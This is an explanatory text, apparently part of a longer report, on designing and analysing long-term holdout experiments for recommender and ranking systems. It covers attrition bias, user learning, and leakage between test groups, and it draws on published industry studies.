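A long-term holdout runs long enough for people to change their habits or leave if they are dissatisfied. But companies use the term for several kinds of experiment, and not all of them test the ranking system.

### What to withhold

| Holdout | What the held-out users get | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Launch holdout | The product without anything launched after a certain date | The combined effect of all those launches |
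| Ranker-off holdout | A plain order, such as newest first | The effect of the whole ranking system |
| Term-removal holdout | The usual ranking formula without one of its terms | The effect of that term, given the rest of the formula |

Sigerson and colleagues report that some platforms use holdouts to track their own progress. A launch holdout suits that purpose, but it is a poor test of a ranker because a year's launches include new buttons, notifications and ad formats as well as ranking changes. A launch that makes the app faster could raise retention enough to hide the harm from a worse ranking. If the ranker was already exploiting clicks when the holdout began, both groups have the problem and comparing them won't reveal it.

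Switching the ranker off isolates its effect but, like any comparison with newest-first order, can't show which part of the ranking caused a difference. Removing one term can. Suppose a feed gives each post the score

2 × P(click) + 5 × P(share) − 10 × P(report)

where P is a predicted probability. If the held-out users get the same formula without the click term, the difference between the groups is the effect of rewarding clicks. The test leaves retrieval unchanged, so it will miss any proxy exploitation at that stage.

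Facebook used this design to test ranking terms that restrain engagement. Its "minimal integrity holdout" removed several quality terms, including one against clickbait. The held-out users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

### Why launches add up to more than the holdout shows

The summed gains from the A/B tests behind a year's launches are usually larger than the gain measured in a launch holdout. One reason is the *winner's curse*. Companies launch the changes that did well in tests, and some of those did well by luck. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that this bias grows with noisier tests and stricter launch thresholds, and shrinks as true effects get larger.

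Suppose a company runs 240 tests in a year. The true effects on active users average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and each test has a standard error of 0.1%. If the company launches every change that shows a significant gain, it will launch about 20. Their estimated gains will average 0.26% and add up to 5.2%, but the true total will be only about 2.6%. Because true effects and noise vary equally here, on average half of each estimated gain is noise.

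The analyst can correct for this by shrinking each estimate toward zero, in this case by half. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, shrink large estimates less. Their formula would keep 66% of an estimate of 0.26% and 96% of an estimate of 1%. This preserves most of the estimated effect of a rare big success, but in the example it would still overstate the effect of an ordinary launch. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) instead recommends splitting each experiment's data, using one part to pick winners and another to estimate their effects.

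Adding up effects also assumes that launches don't interfere with each other. Mudd and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation when effects are small. The approximation fails if, for example, two reminder features each bring back 1% more users alone but only 1.2% together, because they mostly bring back the same people. A company that tests both at once on small, separate groups will count a gain of 2%. If it launches one before testing the other, the second test will measure only the extra 0.2%, and the sum will be the correct 1.2%.

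Some gains also fade after launch. At Pinterest, a test of badging (the small alerts on an app's icon) first raised daily active users by 7%, but the effect later fell to 2.5%. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news homepage that replaced a link to Outlook.com with a button that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the difference shrank rapidly each day. The researchers think people clicked because they expected the old link, and Microsoft stopped the test early.

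Effects that build slowly can make the gain measured by a holdout larger than the sum of the gains measured at each launch. A holdout gain below that sum is weak evidence of proxy exploitation, because luck, overlap between launches and fading novelty can all produce the same result.

### Assigning accounts

Operators commonly assign accounts to a holdout with a hash, a function that turns an account's identifier and a seed into a number that looks random. If the numbers run from 0 to 999, the accounts with numbers 0 to 9 form a 1% holdout. An account always gets the same number, and new accounts enter the groups in the right proportions.

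Pandora, the internet radio service, used this method in its 21-month experiment on audio advertising from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups each had 1% of listeners and received a different number of ads, and a control group had another 10% (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The hash used a seed that no other Pandora experiment had used, so the lasting effects of an earlier treatment could not all fall on one group.

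New listeners joined every group throughout the experiment, so the results covered both new and existing listeners. The analyst should also report results for each separately, because someone who joins in month 10 of a year-long holdout has had only two months of exposure and has no habits from an earlier version of the service.

The held-out policy should apply wherever people use the service. Pandora varied the number of ads only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening, so people who also listened on the website or in a car got a weaker treatment. Unsold ad slots weakened it further. The highest group was meant to hear four times as many ads as the lowest, twelve an hour compared with three, but heard only somewhat more than twice as many.

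Goli and colleagues therefore used the random assignment to estimate the effect of the ads people actually received. If one group was assigned four more ads an hour than another but heard only two more, and listened 1% less, the estimated effect is a 0.5% drop in listening per extra hourly ad rather than 0.25%.

### Freezing or updating the held-out experience

A launch holdout keeps the held-out version frozen except for security fixes and legal changes, which have to reach everyone. But in a test of the ranker, freezing the trained model spoils the comparison. A model trained in January has no data on items that appeared in June, so the deployed policy may do better simply because its data are newer.

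A better approach is to freeze the rule and keep updating the data. If the holdout removes the click term, engineers should leave it out of the holdout for the whole test, but retrain the models that predict shares and reports on the same schedule for both groups. They should also give both groups bug fixes and interface changes on the same day. It is harder to decide whose responses should train the held-out models, because shared training data can let one policy influence the other.

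Engineers will also keep changing the deployed policy. If they double the weight on clicks in month 7, the difference between the groups at month 12 reflects several months of each weight. Sigerson and colleagues list such evolving treatments among the open problems in long experiments. If there are enough users, the operator can keep another group on the original formula. Otherwise, the operator should at least record the date of every change and run a short A/B test of each large one.

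### Fixing outcomes and reading dates

Before the holdout begins, the operator should write down the main outcome, the dates for measuring it and the smallest difference that would matter. The outcome could be the share of assigned accounts that use the service during the last 28 days of month 6, measured again at month 12. Checking clicks in the first week also helps confirm that the two groups are getting different rankings.

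Unplanned readings increase the risk of false alarms. If the policies have identical effects and an analyst tests the accumulated data at ten evenly spaced times, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. Chance variation can also look like steady growth or decline, because a running average changes little from one day to the next. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) discusses such "perceived trends".

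Measuring a single outcome can also be misleading. At Pandora, a heavier ad load reduced how many hours and days people listened, and how likely they were to listen at all in the final month. But it also increased sales of the paid version, which has no ads. An operator who measured satisfaction only by subscriptions would have preferred the heaviest ad load, even though some subscribers were presumably paying to avoid the ads.

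### Choosing the duration

According to the 2026 workshop, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially with that half-life, a test will show about 28% of it after two weeks, 88% after three months and 98% after six.

Advertising effects can take longer. The workshop participants agreed that the effects of changing ad load can still be shifting more than two months into an experiment. In Pandora's experiment, effects after one year could be more than double those at two months. Under the same exponential assumption, that implies a half-life of about two months or more. Goli and colleagues estimated that listeners were three times as sensitive to ads over the full 21 months as a month-long test would have suggested.

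The right duration also depends on the outcome being measured. A second experiment at Pandora changed the ad load for more than seven million users over 18 months. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

Most workshop participants thought that effects seldom change sign over time, except after changes to content quality or relevance signals. A holdout that removes a click or quality term is probably such a change, so an operator testing for proxy exploitation should be especially reluctant to stop after an encouraging first month. For a social feed, three months is reasonable for a first serious reading and six months for a decision, while a service with annual subscriptions may need more than a year. Tests can run much longer. *The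 Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment that ran for nine years.

### Lost identities

On services that assign groups by browser cookie, people who clear their cookies get a new random assignment. With a 1% holdout, 99% of the held-out users who clear their cookies will move to the deployed policy, and almost all the users who replace them will have come from that policy. If people clear 5% of cookies each month, these replacements will make up about 26% of the holdout after six months, and the measured effect on slow outcomes could be as much as a quarter too small.

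Accounts reduce this problem, but people also use services while logged out. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment that kept users in the same groups through day 78. Anyone who logged in, logged out or reset a cookie counted as a different user, so Google also examined the results using only cookies and user IDs that existed before the experiment.

This check removes the newcomers, but it favors people who rarely clear their cookies, and they may use the service differently. It also mistakes people who get a new cookie for people who have left. An operator can estimate how often this happens from people who log in, by counting how many of the cookies that stopped appearing belong to accounts that are still active.

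### Users who leave

Comparing only the people who remain can make a harmful policy look good. In this invented example, the deployed policy drives away half of the occasional users and changes nothing else:

| | Deployed policy | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frequent users still active, at 10 hours a month | 600 | 600 |
| Occasional users still active, at 2 hours a month | 200 | 400 |
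| Hours per remaining user | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Hours per assigned user | 6.4 | 6.8 |

The deployed policy has cut viewing by 6%, but it appears to raise viewing by 18% when only the remaining users are compared. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but it can't keep the remaining users alike if one policy drives more people away.

In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem for a streaming service that starts showing ads between streams. The average effect on ad clicks was +0.32 in the first week and +0.02 in the long run among people who stayed. The total effect on future clicks, including those lost because people left, was −0.70. The researchers built the departures into the simulation, so it shows how large the error can be but not how common it is.

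Counting people who have left as zero fixes the bias in hours and visits, as it does in revenue per assigned user. Sadeghi and colleagues do this when a missing value can reasonably mean zero. The list of people to include must also be independent of the policy. It could contain every account that used the service in the month before the holdout began, plus each new account from its first visit. Counting only accounts active in the final month would bring the bias back.

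Survey answers are harder to handle because the analyst can't simply record a zero for someone who has left. Suppose 75% of the 800 remaining users under the deployed policy are satisfied, compared with 66% of the 1,000 in the holdout. The deployed policy satisfied 60% of its original 1,000 users if none of the 200 who left would have been satisfied, and 80% if all of them would have been. The operator therefore can't tell from the survey which policy satisfied more people without reaching some of those who left.

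An analyst should also check the number of users in each group over time. A mismatch on the first day suggests a fault in the assignment. If the groups start in the right proportions but their numbers of active users later diverge, that difference may be the most important result of the holdout.

### Separating what users learn

People who stay may also learn to respond differently, which researchers call *user learning*. A policy that promotes misleading headlines could get many clicks at first and fewer later, as readers learn to distrust what it shows them. In search advertising, people who have seen many poor ads may stop clicking on ads, which is known as ads blindness, while good ads can make people more likely to click.

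A long A/B test includes this learned effect but doesn't separate it from the immediate effect of the policy. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that in Google's search advertising the learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate one. A change of season or an update elsewhere in the system could alter the immediate effect enough to hide the learned effect. They found it "basically impossible" to remove such changes with a statistical model, so they redesigned the experiment.

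One of their designs adds a *post-period* after the test, when both groups get the same policy and the researchers compare them again. Any difference beyond chance must come from what people experienced earlier. A similar comparison in a pre-period, before the test, checks that the groups were alike to begin with. An operator can easily add a post-period to any holdout, but it gives no result until the main test is over. The first days of the post-period matter most, since people may start to unlearn their habits once the policies are the same.

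Spotify used a comparison of this kind after testing personalized podcast recommendations in 2019. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that large effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. While the recommendations were on the screen, they changed what people played, but brief exposure doesn't seem to have changed what people looked for afterward.

Hohnhold and colleagues developed the *cookie-cookie-day* design to track learning as it happens. One group gets the new policy every day. Each day, the researchers also draw a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who normally get the old policy, and give that sample the new policy for that day only. Both groups see the same policy on the same date, but only the first has had long experience of it.

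Suppose that on day 90 the click rate is 5.0% among people on the old policy, 6.5% among people trying the new policy for a day, and 6.0% among people who have had it for 90 days. The immediate effect is +1.5 percentage points and the learned effect is −0.5. An ordinary A/B test would show only the total of +1.0 percentage points.

*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn adapted the design to member accounts. For each ad density tested, about one million members had that density throughout. A group of about 50 million members normally had the standard density, but had a 0.42% chance of getting the tested one. Over three months, frequent ads made people gradually less likely to click on ads, and sparse ads made them more likely to. These learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, and most were still growing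 when the researchers reported their results.

Members who visited every day settled into a new pattern quickly, while less active members took longer. The total number of interactions with the feed showed no measurable long-term effect, but the number of people who interacted did. Yan and colleagues explain that active members produce most of the interactions, so the total stays steady while less active members change their behavior. An operator who tracked only total interactions could miss the gradual loss of occasional users.

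### Fitting the learning curve

Hohnhold and colleagues found that learning in ten tests of ad load and ranking roughly followed exponential curves. Such a curve can be written as

δ(t) = L × (1 − e^(−βt))

where δ(t) is the learned effect after time t, L is its final size and β is the speed of learning. The half-life is ln 2 / β. If the learned effect on click rate is −1.0% after 30 days and −1.5% after 60, half of the remaining change is happening every 30 days and the final effect will be −2.0%.

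Such forecasts are sensitive to small errors. If the reading at day 60 were −1.4% instead, the same calculation would give a final effect of −1.7%, and a reading of −1.6% would give −2.5%. Google's ten curves shared a common learning rate, so an operator may be able to reduce this sensitivity by using a rate from earlier tests. If those tests show that the half-life is 30 days, the readings of −1.4% and −1.6% give final effects of −1.9% and −2.1%. But the earlier tests have to involve similar changes. Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the user interface much harder to model than changes in ad quality.

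Google's studies usually lasted about three months and influenced large-scale decisions. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked determined whether they learned to ignore ads. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although short tests might have supported showing more.

These designs need more care with a personalized ranker. Someone who has had a policy for 90 days has a different viewing history from someone newly assigned to it, and the ranker uses that history to choose items, so the two can get different items on the same day under the same policy. A cookie-cookie-day comparison would count this difference as user learning, even if neither person's tastes or habits had changed. An operator can check for this by showing both groups the same randomly chosen items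 and comparing their responses.

### Shortening the wait

Running Google's extra groups is complicated, so Sadeghi and colleagues estimate learning from an ordinary A/B test. They subtract the difference between the groups in the first period from the difference in a later one. If the new policy leads by 5% in week 1 and 3% in week 4, the estimated learned effect is −2 percentage points. This assumes that the immediate effect stays constant. If that effect is weaker in December, the drop will wrongly look as if users have learned to dislike the policy.

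Simionato and colleagues at Huawei use the fact that people enter an experiment on different days. To estimate the effect of five days of exposure, an analyst can compare the day 5 results of people who entered on day 0 with those of people who entered that day. The day 6 results give another estimate, from people who entered on days 1 and 6, and so on. Their *multi-cohort* method averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For example, two independent estimates with variances of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the average has a variance of 0.8.

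The researchers tested the method in 100 simulations, using 14 days of clicks from 41,768 users:

| Method | Average width of the 95% interval for the learning curve | Average error in the final effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie-cookie-day | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Subtracting the first-period difference | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| Multi-cohort | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The multi-cohort method measured the learning curve much more precisely, but its forecasts of the final effect were only slightly better. This seriously limits its use in testing a ranking system. If the half-life is a month, about 72% of the effect is still to come after two weeks, and even precise data from those weeks can't show whether the later change will follow the same curve.

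The simulation also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The simulated effects followed the exponential form that the method assumes, and each user's day of entry was random. In a real test, frequent users tend to appear in the first few days and occasional users later, so a comparison between early and late entrants partly reflects differences between frequent and occasional users. The operator can reduce this bias by randomly assigning each account a day to start the new policy.

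Sadeghi and colleagues had found their subtraction method more precise than Google's design, the reverse of the result in the table. The results probably differ because of how many users each method could use. The Microsoft comparison split all users into two equal groups for the subtraction method and into 14 groups for Google's design. The Huawei version of the subtraction method used only people who entered at the start.

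Another approach is to model how people move between states, such as active and inactive. *Experimenting on Markov Decision Processes with Local Treatments* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2024) uses short experiments to estimate these movements and then calculates the long-run result. Suppose 90% of active users in the holdout are still active the next week, compared with 88% under the deployed policy, and 10% of inactive users return each week in both groups. In the long run, 50% of the holdout will be active at any time, compared with about 45% under the deployed policy, so a two-point difference in weekly retention leads to a difference of about five points in the share of users who are active.

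The calculation assumes that what people do next depends only on their current state and the policy, not on how long they have had that policy. If people tire of a narrow feed over several months, an active user in month 6 will be more likely to leave than an active user in week 1, so a forecast from the first few weeks will underestimate the loss.

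## When the treatment reaches the comparison group

A long-term holdout gives people time to react to a policy, but the held-out users still share a service with everyone else. They watch the same creators' videos, and engineers often train both groups' models on the same log. *Leakage* occurs when one group's policy affects the other's results through these shared parts. Holdouts are usually small, so most leakage runs from the deployed policy into the holdout, where it can hide much of a narrow policy's harm.

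### Three routes between the groups

The treatment and comparison groups usually draw on the same pool of content. Suppose a video service gives new videos more exposure, but only for half of its users. Some of those videos collect enough likes to rank well for the other half too, so comparing the groups understates what the change did for new videos. Harm can spread to a holdout in the same way. If the deployed policy ranks new videos low for 99% of users, few of those videos find an audience, and the 1% on a broader policy have fewer proven videos to choose from. The difference between the groups doesn't measure this harm because it affects both.

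The groups may also share training data. Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023), in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*, explain how this affects tests of Amazon's product search. If a new ranking moves a good product up, the product collects more clicks. The old ranking uses the same click records, so it moves the product up too. The researchers expect this to bias the measured improvement toward zero.

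The bias can be worse than that. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, model a user's outcome as the direct effect of a policy plus a benefit from the data that similar users generate. Suppose a narrow policy would satisfy 50% of users through its ranking rule alone, and a broad policy 49%. Data adds 2 percentage points if everyone uses the narrow policy and 6 if everyone uses the broad one, which collects evidence about more items:

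| Situation | Satisfied under narrow policy | Satisfied under broad policy | Gain from broad policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same policy | 52% | 55% | +3 points |
| Half-and-half test, shared training data | 54% | 53% | −1 point |
| Half-and-half test, separate training data | 51% | 52% | +1 point |

With shared data, both groups get an average benefit of 4 points, so the test measures only the broad policy's immediate loss. Separating the data gives the measured effect the correct sign but doesn't recover the full gain, because each policy learns from half as much data. Showing less certain items often worsens results now and improves them later through better data, so a test with shared data can make a beneficial policy look harmful.

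Creators also respond to the system that most people use. If a creator has 1,000 equally active viewers and ten of them are in a holdout, doubling her views from those ten raises her total by 1%, which gives her little reason to make more videos. A holdout therefore shows how a broad policy performs with the content that a narrow policy has encouraged. Suppose 60% of users stay active under the narrow policy, and 66% would stay active under a broad one once creators had adapted to it. If the broad policy keeps only 61% active with the existing content, the holdout will show a gain of 1 percentage point instead of 6.

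The deployed policy can even look good because of a problem it helped create. In a blog post, *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a former employee of a social media company recalls an internal report in defense of ranking. The company had turned ranking off for a small share of users for a few weeks, and those users spent less time on the service and scrolled past more posts. The former employee objects that creators had spent years posting to a ranked feed, where they could publish masses of mediocre content without penalty because the algorithm filtered it. The few users without ranking got all of it. This is one person's recollection, but the objection applies to any test that gives a small group a newest-first feed.

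A treatment can also reach the control group through friends. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out that people in a control group may engage with posts that friends in the treatment group liked, or buy products those friends told them about. This tends to make the groups more alike, even if each policy trains on its own data.

### Splitting users and content together

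Su and colleagues at Google designed an experiment that separates the pools of content and gives creators a reason to respond. Each arm gets matching shares of users and content, for example 5% of each, and its users see only that content. All of a creator's videos go into the same arm. The shares have to match. If 5% of users explored the entire catalogue, each video would get about a twentieth of the extra exposure a full launch would give it, and little would change for creators.

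The control arm ran the platform's usual recommender, while the other arm reserved slots for new and little-seen videos. Counting all of a video's likes would have rewarded it for this extra exposure. Su and colleagues therefore ended the special treatment once a video had reached a set number of positive interactions, and counted only what it earned afterward:

| Positive interactions needed | Time allowed | Change in number of videos |
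|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The increase was about 50% at every three-month threshold, so the reserved slots did more than add videos that succeeded briefly. The gap between the arms also widened as creators in the exploration arm made more successful videos. An ordinary user test would not have shown this because both groups would have had access to those videos.

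The size of the gain depends on how much the system explores. In a second joint split, Su and colleagues tested a ranking model that had no reserved slots but sometimes favored videos whose predicted appeal was uncertain. The number of videos passing the two seven-day thresholds rose by only 5% to 6%.

Having more successful videos does not necessarily make users happier, so Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week test. Each arm had 5% of traffic, and the treatment hid a random share of the catalogue from each user. The researchers kept the number of candidates for ranking constant. If they hid 20% of videos, the retrieval programs would nominate 125 candidates instead of 100, leaving about 100 to rank.

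The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in videos that could find an audience. Different users lost different videos, so no video disappeared from the whole platform. The test therefore measured the effect of having fewer videos to choose from, without any change in what creators made. The count of satisfied users used predicted survey answers, not actual ones.

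The two experiments suggest that broader exposure helps more videos succeed, and that users benefit from having more such videos. But neither experiment tested both steps together. The second removed videos at random, including hits, whereas exploration adds videos that the usual policy would have passed over. Losing a random tenth of the catalogue could hurt users more than gaining a tenth in new successes would help them. Su and colleagues considered removing only the videos that exploration had found, but decided that the result would depend too much on their particular exploration system. They also say that the benefit may level off as the pool grows.

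Splitting the catalogue leaves each arm with fewer items to rank. If a niche has 40 videos, a 5% arm will contain two on average. Brennan and colleagues show that the smaller catalogue biases the comparison if one policy depends more than the other on having many items to choose from. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) adds that platforms run hundreds of experiments at once, and a joint split for each would require ever-smaller separate markets. The method is therefore better suited to occasional tests of major questions, such as whether the ranker is shrinking the supply of content, than to routine launches.

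### Measuring creators' responses

The short-video app Kwai used a joint split to measure how creators responded to exposure. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks 200 suitable users for every new video and gives these matches 2% of all exposure. It gives expected likes and comments more weight than watch time, because creators can see likes and comments but not watch time. A policy that maximizes watch time could therefore discourage creators even while people watch their videos.

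Over 21 days, the number of creators posting each day gradually rose to 2.9% above the control arm. The control system already favored new videos with little exposure, so this gain was over an existing remedy. The Kwai team also reports that daily users and watch time did not fall. The rise in posting is direct evidence that creators respond to exposure within weeks. But a count of active creators doesn't measure the quality of their videos, and three weeks is too short to see whether people took up or gave up making videos for a living.

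A test can also measure creators' responses without limiting what viewers see. An ordinary test on viewers cannot measure a creator's experience, because that experience depends on which policy each viewer gets. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues at LinkedIn, 2021) describes a method that blends rankings instead. The operator randomly assigns creators to two policies and ranks every viewer's candidates under both. It then builds one list that places each creator's items as close as possible to where they would appear if every creator had that creator's policy.

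Suppose a post from a creator on the new policy would rank third in the new ranking and tenth in the old one. The blended list puts it near third place. A post from a creator on the old policy goes near its place in the old ranking. Two posts can be due for the same position, so the blend is only approximate. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) also prefers blending to showing each viewer only one group's items. But blending gives every viewer a mixture of the two policies, so an operator testing for proxy exploitation can compare creators' output but not viewers' retention.

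### Pinterest's alternative

Pinterest considered Google's joint split but rejected it for three reasons, which Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give in *PinEqualizer*. First, Pinterest recommends images, videos and products on its home feed, in search and beside other items, and dividing all of these collections consistently would take too many resources. Second, users who can see only a small share of the catalogue have a worse experience than usual, so their behavior is a poor guide to what would happen after a launch. Third, the harm to those users limits how many experiments the company can run at once.

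The second objection is sound, and Su and colleagues had measured user satisfaction in a separate test. Pinterest's solution was a *fresh content holdout*. Held-out users see only content that existed before the experiment began. Everyone else can also see newer content, but the production group in the comparison loses an equal amount of content at random, so it doesn't benefit just from having a larger pool.

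Suppose there were 100 million items at the start and creators have since added 25 million. The holdout keeps the original 100 million. The production group loses a random fifth of all 125 million, leaving 80 million old items and 20 million new ones. The two pools are the same size, so a difference in behavior reflects the value of including newer content.

Pinterest reports how much this difference grew between 2024 and 2025:

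| Sessions that Pinterest counts as successful | Growth in the gain from fresh content |
|---|---|
| All sessions, North America | +24% |
| All sessions, other countries | +49% |
| Shopping sessions, North America | +63% |
| Shopping sessions, other countries | +29% |

The 24% is the growth in the gain from fresh content, not the gain in sessions itself. A gain that rises from 1% to 1.24% has grown by 24%, and so has one that rises from 0.1% to 0.124%. Gudmundsson and colleagues do report one gain directly, an 18.5% increase in shopping sessions from fresh content in 2025. They describe this as 5.3 times higher than the gain in other sessions in North America, which suggests that those other sessions gained about 3% to 3.5%.

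Random assignment supports the conclusion that fresh content caused the difference within each year, but it doesn't explain why the difference changed from one year to the next. Pinterest attributes the change to its new system for exploring fresh content, which it had been building since 2024. But creators may have uploaded better content in 2025, or the older content may have dated faster. The gap also depends on how long each holdout had been running, because the held-out pool gets staler every month. Pinterest's report that the number of successful content providers rose by 99% in a year needs the same caution, because it is a before-and-after figure without a control group.

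The holdout also measures something different from Google's experiment. It compares new content with no new content, whereas a test of narrowing needs to compare what creators make under a narrow policy with what they make under a broad one. Fresh content could still be better than stale content even if a narrow policy had driven away half of all creators. A shrinking gap between fresh and stale content would be a reasonable warning of a supply problem, but it would take a joint split or a blended test to tell whether the ranker caused it.

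Pinterest uses ordinary user tests for everyday development, counting positive engagement with content that has not yet had enough exposure to judge. Gudmundsson and colleagues acknowledge that leakage could make these tests underestimate a gain, but they think the effect is small because content is no longer counted once it has been shown to perform well, and because the two groups mostly see different items.

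### Separating the training data

The simplest way to stop leakage through training data is to train each policy only on its own group's responses. But if a holdout keeps 1% of users on the broad policy and the other 99% on the narrow one, the broad policy will learn from about a ninety-ninth as much data and may perform worse for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy with three groups. The operator could put 5% of users on the broad policy and 5% on the narrow one, train each policy on its own 5%, and leave everyone else out of the comparison. Both policies then have the same reduction in data, although it may still hurt one more than the other.

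Brennan and colleagues compared several designs in a simulation with 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommenders. In the worst cases, sharing data made a recommender's results look almost ten times better than if it had run alone. Separating the data, using joint splits and assigning whole clusters of similar users each reduced the average error. In the main setting, joint splits worked best and clusters worst, but clusters did not create a new bias by shrinking the data or the catalogue. The simulation was far smaller than any real service, so the methods may rank differently on one.

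They also found signs of leakage in a large live recommender. An experiment had boosted recent content in 25% of countries. Among the other countries, engagement with recent content rose more where viewing habits were similar to those in the boosted countries. The shared model had apparently learned from the boosted countries which new content was worth showing elsewhere. This is only a correlation, and countries with similar tastes might have followed the same trend anyway.

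*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the shared log instead of splitting the data, and training each policy with less weight on data it would have been unlikely to collect itself. Like inverse propensity scoring, this method depends on accurate propensities, here for both policies.

*PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service, that separated the downside of showing exploratory videos from the benefit of learning from them. The researchers divided users into four groups. Two groups got exploratory videos, which made up about 6% of their impressions, and two did not. Within each pair, one group had a model whose training data included responses to exploratory videos, and the other had a model trained without them. The researchers randomly removed ordinary data from the first model's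 training set so that both sets were the same size.

They compared three of the groups with users who had neither exploratory videos nor the model trained on them:

| Exploratory videos shown | Model trained on exploratory data | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change | +3.50% |

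A "strong connection" means a user engaged with the same creator's videos at least a set number of times within a set period. Showing unfamiliar creators reduced engagement somewhat, but the resulting data improved recommendations even for people who never saw the exploratory videos. An ordinary test with one shared model would have given both groups the 0.28% benefit from that data and mostly measured the loss of engagement.

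Connections rose far more when users had both the videos and the improved model than expected from their separate effects, perhaps because the model had learned which unfamiliar creators each person would like. But the experiment lasted only four weeks and all four groups shared the same videos, so it could not measure how creators responded. Engagement and repeated engagement with a creator are also close to what a video ranker usually optimizes, so the results are weak evidence of whether viewers were more satisfied.

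In a related test, Su and colleagues collected data from one group with exploration and another without it, then trained a model on each set. They served both models through the same system with exploration switched off, so any difference between the models came from their data. Users of the model trained on exploratory data were more satisfied, by the platform's measure, and the gain was still growing after three months.

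### Randomizing searches instead of people

Much of what a product search system learns is specific to one search query and item, such as how often people who search for "desk lamp" click on a given lamp. Musgrave and colleagues at Amazon therefore randomly assigned a policy to each query. Everyone who searched for "desk lamp" got one policy, and everyone who searched for "garden hose" might get the other. Clicks on lamps could then improve later lamp searches without affecting the comparison group.

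They tested a policy that gave new products a temporary boost while their click rates were uncertain, once with users as the unit of randomization and once with searches:

| Outcome | Randomized by user, with 95% interval | Randomized by search, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases | −0.02% (−0.21% to 0.17%) | +0.66% (0.28% to 1.03%) |
| Purchases of new products | +0.48% (−0.24% to 1.21%) | +2.21% (0.23% to 4.19%) |

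If the two tests were otherwise comparable, the gap between their estimates for all purchases is probably not due to chance. Chance could still explain the gap for new products, where the intervals are much wider. The user test was precise enough to rule out a gain as large as 0.66%, so an operator who relied on it alone might have dropped a useful policy.

Randomizing searches gives noisy results because a few popular searches account for much of the traffic. Musgrave and colleagues reduced the noise by predicting each search's purchases from its earlier record, then comparing how far each group's purchases differed from the predictions. More seriously, the same shopper gets different policies for different searches, so the test cannot measure whether a policy makes people return next month. The design also doesn't suit a feed that people open without searching.

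### A sleep reminder that changed the feed

Amazon's user test missed the learning because it was stored in click records that all users shared. When a recommender stores much of what it learns separately for each user, a user test can detect the change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an example from a large Chinese short-video app.

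In the spring of 2022, the app ran a campaign against late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the app raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one of them appeared in the user's feed. About 18% of the treatment group received one of the videos, compared with 2% of the control group.

The campaign backfired in its first week, when late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, but the difference in total use had become too small to detect after about six weeks.

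Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and that it changed their feeds because of how they responded to the reminders. They inferred the model's retraining from what the app showed afterward, and did not observe it directly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group. The categories that gained most were generally those the app had already tended to show to people who liked celebrity videos.

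If the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content, the researchers would have expected people to become especially likely to watch celebrity videos and related categories when the app recommended them. Instead, people became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. This supports the researchers' explanation but does not prove it. Recommendations depend on what people watch, so a change in viewers' habits would also have changed their feeds.

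Luo and colleagues interpret the result as better matching between people and videos. But the campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, and the system raised engagement at the expense of that goal. The study did not measure sleep or well-being, so it cannot show whether viewers were worse off overall.

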